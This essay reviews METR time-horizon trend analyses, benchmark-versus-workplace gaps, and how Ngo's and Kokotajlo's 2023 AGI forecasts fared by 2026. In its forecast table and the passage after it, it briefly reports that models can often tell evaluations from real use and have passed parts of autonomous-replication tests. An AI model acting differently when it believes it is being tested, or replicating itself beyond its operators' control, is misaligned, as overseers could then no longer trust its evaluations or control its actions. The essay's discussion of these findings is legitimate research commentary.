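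ErnestScribbler's independent *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and mostly supported Kwa. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The trend is more robust because if every task is really twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles but the time between doublings stays the same. The trend would change if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

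A factor of 2.3 is tolerable for Ngo's levels. It would put a 27-hour horizon between 12 and 62 hours, which is still more than a working day and less than a working month.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned the more basic assumption that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. They reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models, replacing the straight line in $\log_2 t$ with a flexible curve. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the simpler curve did on all 12 of their measures.

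Kwa had recommended such a flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks, and explained that METR had too few and wanted a method that was easy to understand. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth in horizons. But much of the distance between Ngo's 1-minute and 1-hour levels lies within the flat region, so a model might get from one to the other with less improvement than a 60-fold increase suggests. They also see no reason why the straight-line relationship should continue for tasks much longer than METR's current ones. Difficulty could flatten out again or rise steeply before tasks reach one month.

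### The gap between benchmarks and the workplace

None of these reanalyses can show whether METR's tasks resemble ordinary work. Better evidence comes from inside the AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI published more detailed data in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

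These announcements are compatible, because an agent can do some tasks that take days and still fail at half of those that take an afternoon. If success falls steadily with task length, a 46% success rate on tasks that take two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of very roughly two hours, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam argues that the gap is even larger. He compared horizons at 80% success and found that the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, he used an estimate of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's 80% horizon was about 12 minutes.

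However, the 26.7 hours comes from an extrapolation that converts scores on Epoch's general capabilities index into METR horizons, not from a METR measurement. METR's highest figure in November was about the same, but for 50% success rather than 80%. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, it is between five and six hours, and the gap shrinks from 133-fold to about 27-fold. This crude correction suggests that much of Naam's headline number comes from the extrapolation.

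Naam also answers the objection that some of the workplace tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks would lower an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one. Suppose 15% of the tasks were impossible. An agent would then need to complete 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall, but only 59% to reach 50%. METR's suite largely avoids this problem because most of its tasks have been completed by at least one person.

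Even after these corrections, a considerable gap remains. METR had warned that its tasks were much "cleaner" than real work, and Kwa shares Scholl's concern that companies can train their models on such tasks. Naam's more worrying claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Five months is a short time, and the kinds of work employees hand to agents may have changed as the agents improved. But if slower growth persisted on a fixed set of workplace tasks, METR's doubling time would be a poor guide to when AI will reach Ngo's higher levels outside benchmarks.

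## What was forecast in 2023 and what happened

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo wrote that the AI systems of May 2023 were 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs. Kokotajlo asked in the comments how long it would take before AI could work coherently towards a goal for several days. Ngo's answer, which he called "very haphazard", was six to seven years. He took AI to be at one second, counted 10,000 seconds in a day, and guessed that *t* would grow tenfold every 1.5 years. After *y* years, then,

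$$t = t_0 \times 10^{\,y/1.5}.$$

One day is four factors of ten above one second. At 1.5 years per factor, reaching one day takes six years, and reaching several days takes a little longer. The doubling time is 1.5 × log<sub>10</sub> 2 ≈ 0.45 years, or 5.4 months.

Ngo's rate of 1.5 years per tenfold increase in *t* doesn't quite agree with his estimate of "a couple of years" to reach one hour. At that rate, a system at one minute in May 2023 would take 2.7 years and reach one hour in early 2026, while a system at one second would take 5.3 years and reach it in 2028. Getting from one minute to one hour in two years would require *t* to double every four months. Ngo did say he could probably be convinced to double or halve the 1.5 years, which allows for any doubling time between 2.7 and 10.8 months.

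Kokotajlo thought the rate itself would rise. He set out both views in a table, in seconds. The column for Ngo is Kokotajlo's reconstruction.

| Year | Ngo, as Kokotajlo understood him | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 5 |
| 2024 | 5 | 15 |
| 2025 | 25 | 100 |
| 2026 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2027 | 500 | infinity ("singularity") |

Kokotajlo gave two reasons. First, an AI that was really good at all 2,000-second tasks (about half an hour) would generalize to much longer ones with only a bit more scaling and tuning. Second, it could do a large part of AI research. That would get it to 10,000 seconds in less than a year, which would speed up research further, and so on. He noted unhappily that his forecast and Ngo's barely diverge until it is "pretty much too late". He expected Ngo to measure the growth rate and assume it would continue, while he would watch for signs that AI research was speeding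 up.

There is also a purely mathematical argument for acceleration, which METR (2026) called good in its January note on the limits of time horizons. An AI that can do everything people can do has no longest task, so its horizon is infinite, but a horizon that doubles at a fixed rate never becomes infinite. If such an AI ever arrives, growth must speed up first. The argument doesn't show when this would happen, and it holds whether or not AI research causes the speedup.

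### Growth since 2023

Ngo's guess about the growth rate was very good. His doubling time of 5.4 months, or 165 days, is exactly what METR found on its original tasks for models released since 2023. The exact match is luck, since the larger set of tasks gave 131 days. Growth has also been faster recently, and early in 2026 *METR Time Horizons* put it at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under METR's old estimate. Ngo's guess works out at 4.6-fold a year, which is too low for the last two years but well within the range he gave.

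The levels can't be compared in the same way, because METR tests mostly software and sets a different standard for passing. GPT-5's original horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (8,220 seconds) is more than 80 times either of the figures for 2025 in Kokotajlo's table, 25 and 100 seconds, but that gap doesn't measure how far off the two men were. Even the growth rates are comparable only if AI has improved at other work about as fast as at software.

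Kokotajlo expected AI to accelerate AI research, but in August 2025 there was little sign of this. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) described arguments that METR's horizon might have reached eight hours by then, and concluded that progress had probably been a little faster than the historical rate.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, so the increase is more believable than the exact share. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models choose good experiments, a skill that matters more once code takes little effort to write. On eight open-ended research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing power 2.3 times as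 efficiently as the best of the human experts' attempts.

Neither result shows that better models are arriving sooner. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months shows no further acceleration. It implies tenfold growth per year, half the 20-fold growth in Kokotajlo's table between 2025 and 2026. AI may be speeding up research while each further improvement gets harder to find, which would make the trend look steady. Kokotajlo's forecast for 2027 is still unresolved.

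### The list for the end of 2025

Ngo also listed ten things he thought AI would more likely than not do by the end of 2025. He guessed that most of them would take about two years, but allowed 2.75 years because other people would apply different standards. Someone turned the list into questions on Manifold, where users bet play money. Most of the questions drew few bets at first.

| Prediction | Best evidence at the deadline | Verdict |
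|---|---|---|
| Human-level situational awareness, such as understanding that it is a neural net and how its actions affect the world | Models could often tell a test from real use, but people did better | Disputed |
| Better multi-step plans, across many domains, than any one person | Nobody had compared how such plans turned out | Untestable in practice |
| Better peer reviews than most reviewers | Traders gave this 73% in August 2025, but disagreed about the test | Disputed |
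| Designing, coding and distributing whole apps, except the most complex | AI tools could generate simple apps | Met as worded |
| Beating any human on any computer task that takes an office worker 10 minutes | The best agents failed at least a fifth of tasks on a test with mostly shorter ones | Missed |
| Award-winning short stories and publishable 50,000-word books | Allegations about prize-winning stories, without proof | Disputed |
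| Coherent five-minute films | Models made short clips, which people joined and edited | Missed, unless human editing is allowed |
| Passing the 2023 tests of autonomous replication | Models passed many parts of a newer test, but not all | Disputed |
| 5% of US adults reporting repeated romantic or sexual chats with AI, and 1% a strong attachment | 19% had tried a simulated romantic partner | First half probably met |
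| Cooperation between AIs without training for it | Simulated characters organized a party together | Met |

Several of these verdicts depend on a single study. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that the best model recognized tests much better than chance but not as well as people did, and recognizing tests is only one part of situational awareness. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) is a different test from the replication test Ngo named, which GPT-4 had failed. The 19% comes from *Counterfeit Connections* (2025), a survey by Willoughby and colleagues. Some of that 19% will have tried a simulated partner only once, but Ngo's 5% would be reached if about a quarter of them had gone back.

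*Generative Agents*, published by Park and colleagues in April 2023, days after Ngo's thread, showed AI characters cooperating. A language model played 25 characters in a simulated town, and the researchers gave one of them the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The characters then spread the invitations themselves, and several turned up at the right time.

Manifold's question about apps, *Neural Nets will be able to design, code and distribute whole apps*, was much harder to satisfy than Ngo's forecast. It required an app to reach a threshold such as 100,000 users or 10,000 people paying a dollar each, and traders gave that a 29% chance in November 2025. An AI could meet Ngo's forecast with a good app that nobody wanted, because he had said nothing about customers.

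The ten-minute forecast was the most clearly wrong. Manifold's prediction market *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks* resolved to "no" on 17 January 2026. Its creator had planned to ask people for counterexamples and judge them personally. One user described adding an auto-save feature to some filters in a company's software, which took someone who knew the code 5 to 10 minutes. The creator agreed that such a task would count. One good counterexample was enough for a "no", so we can infer little from the result about how often AI failed.

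OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, is a better guide. Its tasks took people a median of two minutes, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The best AI score by the end of 2025 was between 70% and 80%, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, which is well short of "any computer task". However, people in the original OSWorld study completed only about 72% of the tasks, so AI was roughly level with them on average. Ngo's forecast failed largely because he wrote "any" in it, but "most" in his definition of t-AGI.

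Ngo's forecast of ten minutes on every office task makes sense only if he was starting from well above one second. At his own growth rate, a system at one second in March 2023 would have reached 68 seconds by the end of 2025, and one at one minute would have reached 68 minutes.

The peer review forecast was disputed for a different reason. Manifold's *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025* was to be settled by asking Ngo in January 2026. He would compare AI with the median reviewer at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, on whether readers who didn't know who had written the reviews preferred the AI's, and on whether it caught important errors. If AI won on only one, the question would resolve to 50%.

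Some traders thought the bar was very low. The question's creator looked through reviews of rejected papers from 2024 and guessed that over 10% of them made no substantial comment on the content. Another trader replied that most papers have no egregious flaw, so much of the value of review comes from catching the few that do. The trader compared this to airport security, where a program that always answers "no bomb" is right about nearly every bag, but nobody would say it outperforms the staff. This is a good objection to using AI as the only reviewer. It matters less for Ngo's forecast, which was about doing better than "most peer reviewers", including the ones who barely read the paper. The two sides were betting on different interpretations of the question, and 73% seems reasonable under Ngo's.

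Anyone who wins a fiction prize with an AI-written story has a strong reason to hide it. In 2026 readers accused the Caribbean winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Kejera, in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026), reports that the detection program Pangram flagged that story and winning stories by two other writers as at least partly AI-made. Kejera considers such programs unreliable and biased against non-standard English. According to Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026), the Commonwealth Foundation was satisfied that the author had used no AI, and the story won the overall prize.

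The same thing happened with the Caine Prize for African Writing that October. *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that Pangram had flagged the whole winning story as AI-written, except for a quoted poem. The author denied it, and the prize's own review found "no evidence" of AI use, according to Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner* (2026).

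These cases also came after Ngo's deadline. The closest to it is an allegation about a 2025 Commonwealth winner, in an article listed on the *‘fiction by AI’ tag* page of the writer Gwern's website. The accusations are evidence that AI could write prize-winning stories roughly when Ngo said it would only if the detectors are right. An entry openly written by AI and judged blind would be much more informative.

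Three of the five forecasts with a fairly clear outcome came true, counting the first half of the one about romance. That is about what you'd expect from someone who gave each a bit more than a 50% chance, though five forecasts are far too few to test calibration. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of other people's forecasts, found that most had overestimated AI. It notes that people who expect impressive progress soon are more likely to make notable short-term predictions.

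### Where people were supposed to stay ahead

Ngo expected that at the end of 2025 the best humans would still be better than AI, though much slower, at writing novels, pursuing a plan robustly over several days, making scientific breakthroughs and doing typical manual labor. He was right about all four. Kokotajlo had replied that AI would do these things by the end of 2027, though manual labor might take another year or two.

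Mathematics changed the most. Ngo counted new theorems among the breakthroughs, but expected AI to have proved at least one. Manifold's market *Neural Nets will generate at least 1 scientific breakthrough or novel theorem* stood at 38% in April 2025, partly because traders couldn't agree on what was novel. They argued over whether a faster sorting routine found by a neural network in 2023 was impressive enough. A month later, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. That proves a new bound, so it should count as a theorem, but it didn't put AI ahead of the best mathematicians.

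In July 2026, several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a year after all had failed to solve the hardest problem. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) also reports that AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions within a couple of months, with proofs or counterexamples verified by proof-checking software. In October, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI's help, followed in November.

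It would now be hard to argue that the best humans are better at proving theorems. These results are also hard to place on a scale based on task length. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, yet a proof came when METR's longest horizon for public models, on far more ordinary tasks, was 27 hours. Proofs may be a special case, because a computer can check them and mathematicians had already posed these questions. These results don't test whether AI can make breakthroughs that require new experiments or a new question.

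At the deadline, it was fairly clear that AI could not yet robustly carry out plans lasting several days. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours, as Cotra notes, and that was for software tasks at only a 50% success rate. Then in July 2026, Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he had moved the roughly 535,000 lines of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

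The rewrite involved coherent work on one goal for much longer than Ngo's "multiple days", three years before the earliest date he gave Kokotajlo. But it is unusually easy to stay on course when translating a program, because the old version shows exactly what the new one should do. An engineer was also there to notice problems. The rewrite is good evidence that Ngo's six to seven years was too long for supervised software projects. It is much weaker evidence about running a business for two weeks, where mistakes are harder to spot.

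Less has changed for novels. Manifold's *Will a book claimed to be written by an AI* resolved "no" because no such book had made the New York Times bestseller list by the end of 2025. Sales are a poor measure of quality, though, and a publisher might not admit to using AI. BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026) also reports a 2026 dispute over AI use at France's Goncourt prize, which ended with the withdrawal of a first-time novelist who denies using it. Even if the allegation were true, a novel good enough to compete for a prize could be well short of the best human work.

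The prediction about manual labor was probably the safest of the four. In late 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus was still predicting that home robots such as Tesla's Optimus would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026. Kokotajlo, who expected everything else to happen much sooner than Ngo did, also thought manual labor might take longest.
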